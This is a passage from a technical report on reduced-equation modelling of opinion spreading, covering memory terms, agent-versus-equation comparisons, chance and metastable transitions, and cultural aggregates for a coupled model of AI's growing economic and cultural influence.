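$F_0$ is the best prediction from the present value alone, within the class of functions the modeller allows. The functions $F_k$ are the memory terms, and ξ is the remaining effect of the initial hidden state. Modellers usually treat ξ as random noise because they cannot observe it, though it need not be random. The reduced model can need memory terms even if the agents remember nothing, because past values of the aggregate carry information about the discarded variables.

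A population with two separate halves shows how this works. Both halves are moving towards an equilibrium of 75%, but one closes 10% of its remaining gap each month and the other closes 50%. If x is 60% this month, it could be 61.5% or 67.5% next month, depending on which half still has a gap to close. Last month's value settles the question. If it was 58%, the slow half is the one still moving, and if it was 45%, it is the fast half. Writing d for the average gap to equilibrium, and $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ for the fractions of the gap that remain after a month, the exact equation is

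$$d_{t+1} = (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,d_t - \lambda_1\lambda_2\,d_{t-1} = 1.4\,d_t - 0.45\,d_{t-1}.$$

Here two values of the aggregate contain as much information as the two separate gaps. More groups or more complicated rules may require more past values. If the discarded variables soon stop depending on their earlier state, the memory terms quickly become negligible.

### How much memory an opinion model needs

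In *Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading*, Wulkow, Koltai and Schütte (2022) tested this on 5,000 simulated agents with three opinions. At each step, every agent picks a random contact and may adopt that contact's opinion. The probability of adopting it is 16.5% for moves from opinion 1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 1, and 3% for the reverse moves, so the opinions tend to replace one another in a cycle. Wulkow and colleagues fitted equations that use different numbers of past values to data from 12 simulation runs, then tested their predictions on eight other runs.

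When everyone could meet everyone, the present shares were enough. Sparse regression recovered every coefficient of the exact equation to within 0.001, and adding past values did not improve the predictions.

They then divided the agents into two fully connected groups of 2,500 with very different starting opinions. Only about 625 links joined the two groups, compared with more than six million inside them, so each group's opinions went through the cycle largely on their own. Equations that used only the present shares predicted the next 20 steps poorly. Adding one earlier value greatly improved the predictions, but using more than ten values brought no visible gain. With five groups of 1,000, errors continued to fall slightly up to about 20 values.

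The sparse equation for the two-group case shows what the earlier value contributes. For the share with opinion 1 it was

$$x_{t+1} = 1.9691\,x_t - 0.9700\,x_{t-1},$$

which is nearly the same as repeating 97% of the last change. The present share alone does not reveal whether an opinion is rising or falling, because that depends on which group holds it.

This equation suits only short predictions. Over hundreds of steps, it and the matching equation for opinion 2 send both shares to zero, which would leave everyone with opinion 3. Nothing in the agents' rules favours opinion 3, so this outcome comes entirely from the fit. Wulkow and colleagues also tried two groups with no links and no randomness. Two values then reproduced 400 steps with a relative error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ when the groups started from mirror-image shares, but the predictions diverged when they started from other shares. A coupled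 model has to run for decades, so a good 20-step prediction is not a sufficient test.

The Mori–Zwanzig formula makes fitting easier because it adds up separate functions of each past value and never multiplies values from different times. With five candidate functions and ten values, the regression has 50 terms. Allowing every combination across times would give almost ten million.

### Memory in a coupled model

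A coupled model without memory calculates the next step from the present x and K alone. If memory is included, two countries with the same opinion share and the same economy today can develop differently because their histories differ. The groups of language models that stayed on their new side after the fixed agents had left did not show this kind of memory, since their present share was enough to predict what came next.

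A model with memory also needs more than one opinion poll to start it, and polling errors affect its predictions more. In the example with two halves, an error of one percentage point in last month's share shifts the prediction for next month by 0.45 points, in addition to the effect of any error in the present share.

The modeller can either keep past values of x in the equation or add a variable that carries the missing information, such as a separate share for each community or the density of active links. Past values are easier to obtain because they require only a series of polls. But the memory coefficients depend on conditions at the time of the fit. The coefficients 1.4 and 0.45 come from the speeds at which the two halves respond. If a growing AI sector strengthens the source, both speeds change, and the old coefficients give wrong predictions. Separate equations for the two halves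 already contain s(K), so they adjust without a new fit. An extra variable is therefore usually the better choice for a model in which the economy is meant to change culture, provided someone can measure that variable.

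## When differential equations and agent simulations of the same process disagree

A reduced equation always behaves somewhat differently from the agents it replaces. In a coupled model, the difference matters if it changes how the economic and political equations behave. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2007) measured such differences for a contagious disease, which spreads in much the same way as rumours, new products and financial panics.

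A dispute about smallpox vaccination shows why differential equations and agent simulations are difficult to compare. In 2002, Kaplan, Craft and Wein used differential equations to argue for vaccinating a whole city after an attack. Halloran and colleagues used an agent simulation and favoured vaccinating only the contacts of infected people. When Kaplan and colleagues put Halloran's parameters into their equations, they closely reproduced the agent results, so the disagreement came mostly from the parameters and not from the equations ignoring contact networks. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same parameters in both models.

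### Ten thousand simulated epidemics

In Rahmandad and Sterman's model, susceptible people become exposed, then ill, and finally recover or die. With their parameters, the equation for new infections is

$$\text{new infections per day} = (0.2\,E + 0.075\,I)\,\frac{S}{N},$$

where E people are exposed, I are ill and S are still susceptible. The factor S/N comes from the mean-field assumption. Exposure and illness each last 15 days on average, so the first cases each infect 0.2 × 15 + 0.075 × 15 = 4.125 others. Epidemiologists call this number $R_0$.

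The agent version had 200 people, two of whom were exposed at the start. Rahmandad and Sterman connected them in five ways: everyone to everyone, at random, in a scale-free network with a few hubs, in a ring where each person knew only the five nearest people on each side, and in a "small world", which is the same ring with 5% of links redirected at random. Every network except the first averaged ten links per person. Each network had two versions, one where people were alike and one where some were up to seven times as sociable as others and people with more links had more contacts. The average contact rate matched the equation throughout. Rahmandad and Sterman ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times.

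The table gives the averages, first for people who are alike and then for people who differ. A dagger marks an equation value outside the range that contains 95% of runs.

| | Day of peak | Ill at peak (%) | Ever infected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 48 | 27.1 | 98 |
| Everyone connected | 50 / 45 | 29.1 / 27.1 | 97 / 90† |
| Random | 53 / 50 | 26.5 / 25.1 | 92† / 86† |
| Scale-free | 61 / 44 | 24.6 / 23.9 | 92† / 80† |
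| Small world | 87 / 84 | 18.1† / 16.5† | 92 / 83† |
| Ring | 84 / 75 | 9.3† / 8.5† | 65 / 51† |

The equation's result fell inside the range in all ten conditions for the day of the peak, in six for the share ill at the peak, and in only three for total infections. Rahmandad and Sterman conclude that the differences are statistically significant but often too small to matter in practice. An earlier version, Rahmandad's *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (2004), reported that they were not statistically significant.

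However, a prediction can easily fall inside a wide range. In small-world networks of people who differ, 95% of runs peaked between day 7 and day 176, so almost any prediction would have passed. On the ring with people who are alike, the equation's total infections fell within the range even though they were 33 percentage points too high on average. Rahmandad and Sterman also repeated the experiment with 50 and 800 people. Across all conditions and measures, the equation was inside the range in 26 of 30 cases with 50 people, 19 with 200 and 18 with 800. Some of its success in small groups therefore came from noise, so the same success cannot be expected in a model of a whole country.

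### A good fit with the wrong parameters

Epidemiologists often have to estimate a disease's parameters from case counts. Rahmandad and Sterman imitated this by treating 2,000 of the agent runs as real outbreaks. For each one, they adjusted the two infection rates and the incubation time to fit the equation to the cumulative cases as closely as possible. The fits were very close, with a median R² of at least 0.985 in every condition, even on the ring.

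The fitted parameters were wrong, though. The true $R_0$ was always 4.125. The median estimate was 4.21 when everyone was connected and alike, but 2.27 in the scale-free network of people who differ and 1.35 in the corresponding ring. In the equation, $R_0$ and the total share infected, F, determine each other:

$$R_0 = -\frac{\ln(1-F)}{F}.$$

If clustering confines an outbreak to 51% of people, the formula gives $R_0$ = 1.4, and only values near 1.4 can match the case counts.

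The wrong parameters caused errors when conditions changed. Rahmandad and Sterman cut contacts to 15% of their normal level as confirmed cases rose from two to ten. In the scale-free network of people who differ, the outbreak reached 25% of agents on average. The equation with the true parameters gave 19%, while the fitted equations gave an average of 6%. Over all conditions and measures, fitting brought the equation closer to the agent simulation's results in only 7 of 30 cases. The main reason is probably that the most sociable people catch the disease early and then recover, so it spreads quickly at first and slowly later. The fitted equation has the disease spread slowly from the start, which is a serious error if the outbreak ends early. Rahmandad and Sterman note that chance differences between runs may also have contributed.

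An opinion equation fitted to past polls could fail in the same way. Its estimate of the source's strength would include the effect of who talks to whom, so the estimate would be wrong once AI systems changed that pattern.

### Clustering, individual differences and early extinction

An infected person whose contacts also know one another soon runs out of people nearby to infect, even if most of the population is still susceptible. How much this matters depends on how quickly people mix. In *Learning differential equation models from stochastic agent-based model simulations* (2020), agents moved around a grid, reproduced and died. The mean-field equation matched the simulation when births and deaths were slow compared with movement. When births and deaths were 100 times as fast, the agents formed clusters and the equation fitted poorly.

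A larger population does not remove this error. In the Bass model of how new products spread, people adopt a product on their own or because others have it. As a fully connected population grows, the simulated share of adopters approaches the solution of the standard differential equation. *Compartmental limit of discrete Bass models on networks* (2022) proves that the share also converges when people form a ring, but to a different curve. Suppose people adopt on their own at a rate of 0.01 per month, and the influence of others adds up to 0.1. After 30 months, 70% of a very large fully connected population have adopted, but only 51% of a very large ring.

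In Rahmandad and Sterman's models, differences between individuals made epidemics peak earlier and infect fewer people. However, Fibich and Golan (2021), in *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers*, found that a product can spread faster or more slowly when consumers differ both in how readily they adopt it on their own and in how strongly others influence them. *Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity* (2024) reports that a mean-field prediction for two competing ideas became less accurate as people's initial opinions became more varied.

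Such an error arises in the running model when a source with s = 0.1 reaches only half the population. Averaging its strength over everyone gives s = 0.05 and, with a = 0.05, an equilibrium of 66.7%. If the two halves never copy each other, they settle at 75% and 50%, so the true average is 62.5%. If everyone copies everyone at c = 1, the true average is 66.2%. The copying rate affects the average only when people differ, and more copying between the halves makes the simple equation more accurate.

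In an agent simulation, a disease can also die out by chance before it takes off, which cannot happen in the differential equation when $R_0$ is above 1. In the main experiment, between 2% and 7% of runs ended with fewer than 10% of people infected. With $R_0$ halved, between 16% and 46% did. Early extinction matters mostly for ideas that spread only from person to person, because a position that a dominant source keeps promoting cannot permanently die out by chance.

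### Averages passed through a nonlinear response

Suppose a country has two equal regions in which 20% and 80% of people hold the source's position. Each regional government hands decisions to AI if more than half its people hold that position. The national average is 50%, so a single equation for the country predicts no handover, although the second region has already handed over its decisions. If support then rises by two percentage points in both regions, the average reaches 52% and the equation predicts a nationwide handover, but neither region has changed its policy. The average is the right input only if the country decides as a whole, for example by referendum.

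Averaging can also distort the opinion equation itself. One example is the mean-field equation for the tanh rule, a version of which El and colleagues derived for their agents. With β = 2 and no bias, two equally sized regions that do not influence each other can move in opposite directions. In one, the share holding the source's position rises from 90% to 98%. In the other, it falls from 40% to 2%. The national average therefore falls from 65% to 50%, whereas a single equation for the country, starting at 65%, gives a rise to 98%.

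### Comparisons for opinions and social behaviour

Later research on social contagion mostly confirms that clustering slows spread. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated people who become more likely to adopt a behaviour once enough of their contacts have. In most cases, random networks spread the behaviour as far as clustered networks or farther, contrary to earlier theory, which held that clustering helps because people hear from several adopters at once. Clustered networks had a 5% advantage in at most 22% of the parameter combinations. They did best when people almost never adopted before reaching the threshold and almost always did afterwards. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) similarly found that, in networks of rural Chinese households, adding 10% more links at random sped up spread more than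 adding 25% more links between people with a shared contact. An equation that assumes perfect mixing will therefore usually overestimate how fast a position spreads through a clustered society.

The disagreement is more serious when a population has several stable states. Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, studied two groups with fixed opinions whose members decide whether to speak up. Speaking carries a penalty, and people are more willing to speak when their contacts agree and less willing when they object. Mean-field equations broadly matched the simulations, but they also predicted a stable state in which both groups speak, which did not appear in the simulations that tested for it. One reason was that the equations gave the wrong number of like-minded contacts when one group was more selective than the other. Even where the average was right, individuals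 varied so much around it that the state broke down.

Castillo and Cozzo also changed the network gradually in one direction and then back. As the equations predicted, the simulated groups switched between speaking and silence at different points on the way out and on the way back. The gap between these points was narrower than predicted because a few people in unusual positions switched early and helped the rest to follow. A coupled model that used the mean-field equation would therefore make cultural change look harder to reverse than it is, as the equation did for the agents who consult two contacts.

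Populations of language models can be easier to summarise. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), each simulated agent has a probability of using each of several names for an object. When one agent says a name at random, the listener's probabilities move a fraction of the way towards that name. The mean-field equation assumes that all agents have the same probabilities. It overestimates how fast a group agrees when the fraction is small, because agents who already prefer a name vary less in what they say. It underestimates the speed when the fraction is close to 1, because each conversation then changes the listener completely. Even so, a single fitted fraction for each model described how agreement grew in groups of up to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. Fitting several group sizes with one parameter is a harder test than fitting one epidemic with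 three, but the fitted fraction may still differ from the fraction by which any individual agent moves.

### Whether the extra detail is worth it

Rahmandad and Sterman argue that other uncertainties are often larger than the error from aggregation. Raising $R_0$ from 3 to 6, the range of estimates for smallpox, moves the equation's peak from day 64 to day 36 and increases the share ill at the peak from 22% to 32%. This is about as large as the effect of many of the networks. Behaviour has an even larger effect, and cutting contacts reduced total infections in the equation from 98% to 19%. An equation with four variables also runs almost instantly, so a modeller can test many more assumptions about behaviour than with an agent simulation.

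This argument is even stronger for gradual disempowerment, because nobody has measured how a source's influence grows with AI's economic share K, or how public support affects regulation. Simulating a million agents adds little if the modeller has to guess both relationships.

But varying the parameters can only reveal behaviour that the equation allows. For example, no values of a and s will make the running model lock in as conformist agents can. Small differences between models' results can also change decisions. In the scale-free network, cutting contacts spared 75% of the population from infection if people were alike, but 59% if they differed. If the policy is worth adopting only when it spares at least 65%, the first model supports adopting it and the second does not.

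A modeller should therefore vary the structure as well as the parameters, starting with a version that has separate regions. *Mathematical modeling of spatio-temporal population dynamics and application to epidemic spreading* (Winkelmann, Zonker and colleagues, 2022) gives each region its own differential equations and lets individuals move between regions at random times. The computing time does not depend on population size. The method requires people to mix quickly within regions and rarely between them, which is when a single national average is most misleading.

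### A matched-run test

A modeller can test a reduced equation before putting it into a coupled model:

1. Use the same rates for the agents and the equation, without fitting. If the network changes how often people talk on average, rescale the rates to compensate.
2. Run a large population of identical agents who can all meet. If the equation already disagrees with them, look for a programming error or an average taken through a nonlinear rule.
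3. Add the network and the differences between people, and run the simulation with many random seeds. With the spread that Rahmandad and Sterman found for the peak day in small-world networks of identical people, 100 runs give the average to within about three days.
4. Calculate the output that the other equations use, such as support for regulation, separately for each run and each region that makes its own decisions. Then average these outputs and compare the result with the equation's.
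5. Repeat the comparison after an intervention, such as removing the source, and at the highest value of K that the coupled model can reach.

The modeller can check whether a difference is acceptable by feeding both models' outputs into the economic and political equations. If human influence recovers with one output and collapses with the other, the differential equation needs separate regions or another aggregate, even if its value lies well inside the range of the agent runs.

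## Chance, minorities and rare transitions that deterministic equations omit

An average over many simulation runs can match a deterministic equation even when no single run does. A country has only one history, and chance may keep it far from the average for decades. Chance can also move a population out of a stable state, or eliminate a small group whose share never reaches zero in the equation.

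### The running model with chance included

In the running model, the share x drifts at the rate a + s − (2a + s)x. When a and s are much smaller than c, copying causes nearly all the random steps, which add an average squared change of (2c/N)x(1 − x) per month. The probability P(x, t) of finding the population at x then follows the Fokker–Planck equation

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big\{\big[a+s-(2a+s)x\big]P\Big\} + \frac{c}{N}\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[x(1-x)P\big].$$

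Here the equation describes how a single number, x, varies over time or between runs, whereas for opinions on a scale, an equation of this type described how people's opinions were spread at one moment.

In the long run, drift and random steps balance at every value of x, which gives

$$P(x) \propto x^{N(a+s)/c\,-\,1}\,(1-x)^{Na/c\,-\,1}.$$

This is a Beta distribution with parameters N(a + s)/c and Na/c. Its mean is the deterministic equilibrium x* = (a + s)/(2a + s), whatever the population size. Its variance is

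$$\frac{x^*(1-x^*)}{1+N(2a+s)/c}.$$

The copying rate, which drops out of the equation for the average, therefore determines how far a population strays from that average. For c = 1, a = 0.002 and s = 0.001 per month, the mean is always 0.6, but the populations behave very differently:

| N | Standard deviation of x | Time with x below 0.1 | Time with x above 0.9 | Time with a majority against the source |
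|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 22% | 41% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.4% | 5% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | almost none | almost none | 8% |

Once the population has settled, the deterministic equation gives a permanent 60% majority for the source. But a population of 100 spends most of its time close to agreement on one side or the other. If a parliament can pass a law as soon as a majority supports it, and nobody can repeal it later, the last column matters more than the mean.

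Chance deviations in opinion fade at the rate 2a + s, so most of a deviation takes about 200 months to disappear. By the standard formula for mean passage times, 100 agents take roughly 40 years to go from unanimous rejection of the source's position to unanimous support, and nearly 70 years to go back. Someone who watched this population for ten years would probably think its opinion was stable.

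The Beta distribution is an approximation for small a and s. The exact distribution of n, the number of agents who hold the position, is a beta-binomial with the same two parameters. The exact variance of x is the Beta variance multiplied by 1 + (2a + s)/c. The difference is 0.5% here but 20% for the earlier values a = 0.05 and s = 0.1.

### When the two peaks disappear

Without a source, the distribution of x has peaks at 0 and 1 if a is below c/N, is flat if a equals c/N, and has one peak at one half if a is larger. Physicists call this a noise-induced transition because the two peaks come from random copying, not from a tendency to follow the majority. At a = 0.002 and c = 1, the transition happens at 500 agents.

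With a source, the transition happens in two steps. At s = 0.001, the peak at 0 disappears above about 333 agents and the peak at 1 disappears above about 500. Between these sizes, the most likely state is unanimous support for the source, although average support is still 60%.

Unequal numbers of contacts make large swings possible in larger populations. According to *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, the threshold without a source becomes

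$$a_c = \frac{c}{N}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

where μ is the mean number of contacts and $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance across agents. In the earlier population where 10% of agents have 50 contacts and the rest have ten, the two peaks would last until about 870 agents instead of 500. Simulations of 2,500 agents confirmed the direction of the effect. The threshold was almost three times as high on the most unequal network as on a random one, though the formula put it somewhat too high. The paper also found that the fluctuations contain information about the network. If everyone can meet everyone, chance deviations fade at the single rate 2a, while on an unequal network part of each deviation fades much faster. A long record of x could therefore reveal how unequal people's contacts are, which the average cannot.

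With more than two opinions, chance often leaves particular opinions with almost no supporters. Herrerías-Azcué and Galla (2019), in *Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models*, simulated five equally attractive opinions, with a copying rate of 1 and a total rate of spontaneous switching of 0.01. Populations of 50 moved from consensus on one opinion to consensus on another, while populations of 500 usually held a mixture. Between about 100 and 400 agents, the most likely number of supporters of any given opinion is zero. In a population of 250, each opinion averages 20% support but is below 5% more than a quarter of the time, whereas a deterministic equation would give all five opinions a constant 20%.

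### Why some transitions are so rare

In the running model, copying is equally likely to shift opinion in either direction, so chance alone produces the swings. Under the tanh rule, agents respond disproportionately to the majority, so a swing away from the majority happens only if random changes overcome the drift toward it.

In the long run, the population moves from n to n + 1 as often as it moves back, so

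$$P(n)\,W^+(n) = P(n+1)\,W^-(n+1).$$

To get from a stable state to the tipping point, we have to multiply about as many of these ratios as there are agents who must change their minds. That number is proportional to N, so the probability of finding the population at the tipping point is smaller than that of finding it in the stable state by a factor of roughly exp(NΔ). The average waiting time for a transition grows in the same way. Without bias, the tanh rule gives

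$$\Delta = H(x^*) + \frac{\beta m^{*2}}{2} - \ln 2, \qquad H(x) = -x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x),$$

where x* is now the share in one of the stable states and m* = 2x* − 1.

For β = 1.5, the stable states are at 93% and 7%, and Δ is about 0.115. The factor exp(NΔ) is then about 300 for 50 agents and 100,000 for 100 agents. If each agent reconsiders once a month, these factors correspond to about 25 years and 8,000 years. These waiting times are rough because they omit a prefactor that depends on the shape of the distribution near the stable state and the tipping point. The prefactor changes much more slowly with N than the exponential, so the comparison between the two populations is more reliable than either estimate.

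A state is metastable if the group stays in it this long but eventually leaves by chance. Bias can make one state far more durable than the other. For β = 2 and b = 0.2, Δ is 0.039 for escape from the 6% state but 0.80 for escape from the 99% state. With 50 agents, the factors are about 7 and 10¹⁷, so the group would probably soon leave the 6% state, which the bias opposes, and never return by chance.

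Δ also shrinks as a population approaches the point where its state disappears. If b rises from 0.2 to 0.25, just below the critical value of 0.27, Δ for the 6% state falls to 0.0047. For 1,000 agents, the factor drops from about 10¹⁷ to about 110. A deterministic equation keeps this population at a low share until b reaches 0.27, but the agents would probably switch earlier.

Individual preferences can also hold a population in a balanced state for a long time. *Partisan Voter Model* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2023) analyses the population described earlier, in which half the agents have a fixed preference for each opinion, in a version where any agent can meet any other. The deterministic equations again lead to a stable even split, but chance eventually brings a finite population to unanimity, which is permanent without spontaneous switching. When agents adopt their preferred opinion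 with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, the stationary formula gives Δ ≈ 0.005. The factor is about 160 for 1,000 agents and 10²² for 10,000, so the deterministic equations are accurate for a large population over any period that matters.

A larger population therefore weakens the effects of chance under both kinds of rule, but in different ways. Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2025) point out in *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* that the noise-induced transition vanishes as N grows when copying is linear. With spontaneous switching and nonlinear imitation, the transition can survive in an infinite population. Early chance events can then determine which stable state a large conformist public enters, even if that state is almost impossible to leave later.

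### How minority clusters disappear from averages

People who share a minority view often form social clusters, which help the view survive. Averages over many runs can hide these clusters completely.

In *Clustering in co-evolving opinion dynamics* (2026), Zimper, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues derived equations that retain such clusters. In their agent-based model, each person has an opinion and a position in a social space, whose dimensions could be party affiliation and ideology. People move towards their neighbours in this space and shift their opinions towards those of the same neighbours. Random disturbances affect both position and opinion. In simulations with 1,000 agents, clusters formed early, drifted and merged, and each merged cluster then developed a new common opinion.

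In the version where all social positions are equivalent, averaging over many runs gives a flat distribution of people even if every run ends with everyone in one cluster, because the cluster's location varies between runs. Mean-field equations also omit the fluctuations that make clusters wander and meet.

Zimper and colleagues track the number of people at each social position and the sum of their opinions. Both equations contain random terms proportional to 1/√N. When opinions did not affect social movement, the equations closely matched the number and concentration of clusters in 1,000 runs of the agent-based model. A simpler version, which took the size of the random terms from the deterministic solution instead of the current state, did noticeably worse at late times. Adding noise of a fixed size to an equation may therefore fail to reproduce the agents' behaviour.

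The equations matched the agent model less closely when people moved away from those with opposing opinions. In one test, about 90% of agent runs ended with a single cluster, compared with about 80% for the equations. To close the equations in this case, Zimper and colleagues assume that people at the same social position are on the same side of the question. That assumption fails whenever clusters with opposite views overlap, so the equations are least reliable when a minority cluster meets the majority.

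They also applied the model to the General Social Survey in the United States, using 1,355 answers from 1975 about whether the government should cover medical bills. By 2016, the agents, the reduced equations and the survey all showed one main cluster. The reduced equations need little enough computing time to be used for large populations, and they ran about 100 times as fast as stochastic equations for the full distribution. But they still describe a whole social space, so they are better suited to checking a coupled model than to being part of one.

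### Whether nations are too large for chance to matter

With ten million independent agents and the rates in the table, the standard deviation of x is only 0.2 percentage points. For the tanh rule with β = 1.5, exp(NΔ) has about 500,000 digits. Chance therefore seems to matter in committees and villages but not in countries.

This argument assumes that people's random changes of mind are independent. Suppose instead that people change their minds together in blocks of g. Each step is then g times as large but happens 1/g as often, so the squared change per month is g times as large and the effective population size is N/g. Ten million people in blocks of 100,000 would fluctuate like 100 independent agents, with a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.002.

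Real blocks are never that rigid, but weak correlations can also have a large effect. If any two people's yes-or-no answers have correlation r, the average of N answers varies as much as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 limits this number to 100, however many people answer. The formula applies to a simple average at one moment, and the correlation has to be in the unpredictable part of people's answers. If an AI system pushes all its users in the same known direction, its effect belongs in s and not in the noise.

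A source that changes its position unpredictably can make opinion fluctuate even in an infinite population. Caligiuri and Galla (2023), in *Noisy voter models in switching environments*, studied influencers who all support one opinion for a time and then all switch to the other. In the notation of the running model, x moves towards (a + s)/(2a + s) while they support the first opinion and towards a/(2a + s) while they oppose it. If they change sides at rate λ in both directions, the long-run distribution of x between these two values, $x_0$ and $x_1$, is

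$$P(x) \propto \big[(x-x_0)(x_1-x)\big]^{\lambda/(2a+s)\,-\,1}.$$

The distribution has two peaks if λ is below 2a + s, because the population then has time to get close to each equilibrium before the influencers change sides. For a = 0.05 and s = 0.1, x ranges from 25% to 75%, and the peaks appear when the influencers change sides less than once every five months on average. If they change sides once every 20 months, the standard deviation of x is about 0.20, as large as in a population of only 31 independent agents with the same average rates and c = 1. Simulations with 200 agents agreed well with the theory, and the agents' own randomness mainly blurred the peaks.

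When the influencers change sides very quickly, the population cannot follow them. They then have the same effect as extra spontaneous switching, which makes the population more evenly mixed. An unreliable source therefore disturbs public opinion most when it keeps each position for a long time.

Caligiuri and Galla also let the rate at which agents spontaneously switch opinion alternate between two values, with no bias toward either opinion. When the rate changed slowly, a population of about 40 agents alternated between near-consensus and mixed opinion. The distribution of opinion shares had three peaks, which no constant rate produces in their model.

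Shared AI models are one plausible reason for correlated opinions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much diversity groups of language-model agents keep. Each group had 25 agents with different personas, all running on the same small open model. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds, starting with equal numbers on each side. For comparison, the same agents also answered for ten rounds while seeing only their own earlier replies.

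On average, the isolated agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions, so the shared model reduced diversity even without contact. Discussion reduced it further in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. Fadel and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompts, which preserved some variance but mostly delayed its loss by about one round.

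This is good evidence that 25 copies of a model should not count as 25 independent opinions, but it does not give an effective population size. Low variance within a group could come from predictable drift or from a random choice that all agents then share, and only the random choice makes the outcome vary between repeated runs. Runs with different random seeds often ended with different degrees of agreement, but the seeds also changed the agents' starting positions. Researchers would need many runs from the same starting point to estimate an effective size. They would also have to show that the agents' agreement carries over to the people who consult them, which this experiment did not test.

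For a national model, a modeller could try effective sizes (N) of 100, 10,000 and a million, and represent major shared sources separately. It would be a mistake to set N to the number of citizens just because they are separate people, but there is also no evidence for a particular small number.

### Adding chance to a coupled model

The simplest repair is to add noise to the culture equation:

$$dx = \big[a+s(K)-(2a+s(K))x\big]dt + \sqrt{\frac{2c\,x(1-x)}{N_{\text{eff}}}}\;dB,$$

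where dB is a small random change with mean zero and variance dt. The noise fades near 0 and 1, where few pairs of people disagree. Numerical steps can still overshoot these limits, so the program has to keep x between them. The modeller then runs the coupled model many times and reports how often human influence recovers or collapses, instead of giving a single path.

In principle, a modeller could estimate the effective size from past polls, because the variance formula relates it to the observed fluctuations. But when deviations last 200 months, even 50 years of polls contain only about three independent observations. Polls also have sampling error, so a poll of 1,000 people varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance when support is 60%. If the modeller mistook this variation for real movement, the formula would give an effective size of about 200,000, even if national opinion had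 never moved.

Noise that is independent from moment to moment poorly describes a source that keeps a position for years. For such a source, the model can let s or the direction of the source's push change at random times, as Caligiuri and Galla do, and add the smaller noise from individuals.

If opinion spends nearly all its time in one of two metastable states, a jump term is often more practical. The culture variable follows its usual equation within a state and occasionally jumps to the other at a rate proportional to exp(−$N_{\text{eff}}$Δ). *First-passage distributions for the one-dimensional Fokker-Planck equation* (Artime, Khalil and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for one variable on a finite range, the distribution of waiting times always ends in an exponential decay. This justifies a constant rate, because once a population has settled in a metastable state, its chance of leaving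 next month does not depend on how long it has been there. Shortly after a disturbance, the waiting times can follow a different pattern, so a constant rate is unsuitable for a population that starts near the tipping point.

The jump rate has to change with AI's economic share K, because a stronger source lowers Δ for the state it opposes. The rate is also very sensitive to errors in Δ. With an effective size of 100 and Δ = 0.115, a 10% error changes the rate by a factor of about three. Agent simulations can measure the rate directly when jumps are fairly common, but not when they are as rare as once in a billion years.

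A minority with its own contacts or its own reasons for holding its view needs a separate variable, because neither repair can recover a minority that the aggregate has hidden. Some social–climate models treat committed minorities as a separate group in this way. If the minority is very small, the variable should count whole people, so that the group can die out instead of shrinking to a fraction of a person and later growing back.

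A separate variable can also record preferences that people do not currently act on. In the partisan model of 2023, everyone may hold the source's position while half of them still prefer the other one. The share x is then 1, just as it would be if everyone preferred the source's position. Once some people switch spontaneously, the population with divided preferences can return to an even split much more easily than the one with uniform preferences, so a model of whether people could regain influence has to distinguish the two.

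## Which aggregate to keep: diversity, polarization or alignment with a dominant source

A coupled model can include only one or two numbers about culture, and different numbers can give opposite impressions of the same society. The main candidates are alignment with the dominant source, diversity and polarization. In a population with only two opinions, the alignment x determines both diversity and polarization. The choice starts to matter once people can also be undecided.

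### Formulas and two populations

Suppose people can hold the source's position (+1), be neutral (0) or reject it (−1), and let $p_+$, $p_0$ and $p_-$ be the three shares. Alignment x, diversity D and polarization V are then

$$x = p_+, \qquad D = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big), \qquad V = p_+ + p_- - (p_+-p_-)^2.$$

D is the exponential of Shannon entropy. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 3 if all three opinions are equally common, so it measures the effective number of opinions. V is the variance, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the population is at each end. A second sign of polarization is a distribution with two peaks, which here means fewer people in the middle than at either end.

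| Population | +1 / 0 / −1 (%) | x | D | V | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60 / 0 / 40 | 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.96 | yes |
| Three groups | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.6 | 2.59 | 0.64 | no |
| No opponents | 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.24 | no |
| Source in the minority | 40 / 0 / 60 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.96 | yes |

The source has the same support in the first two populations, but the first has a larger share of opponents. If a constitutional change needs a two-thirds majority, opponents in the first population can block it on their own, while those in the second need help from neutral people. Diversity is the same in the first, third and fourth populations, although the source has no opponents in one of them and is in the minority in another. Variance is different in the third population but the same in the first and fourth.

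Four tests help to choose between the candidates:

1. The aggregate's future depends mainly on its own present value.
2. It contains what the economic and political equations respond to.
3. Someone can measure it in a real population.
4. It changes when the feared process advances, which here means people losing influence over their culture.

### Alignment

Alignment does best on the first test. Suppose agents copy one random contact at a time, switch spontaneously at rate a to either of the other two opinions with equal probability, and adopt the source's position at rate s whatever they thought before. Copying cancels as it did with two opinions, and

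$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}(1-x) - ax + s(1-x).$$

Alignment with a dominant source does not depend on how everyone else divides between neutrality and opposition. A referendum counts alignment, and a one-question poll can measure it.

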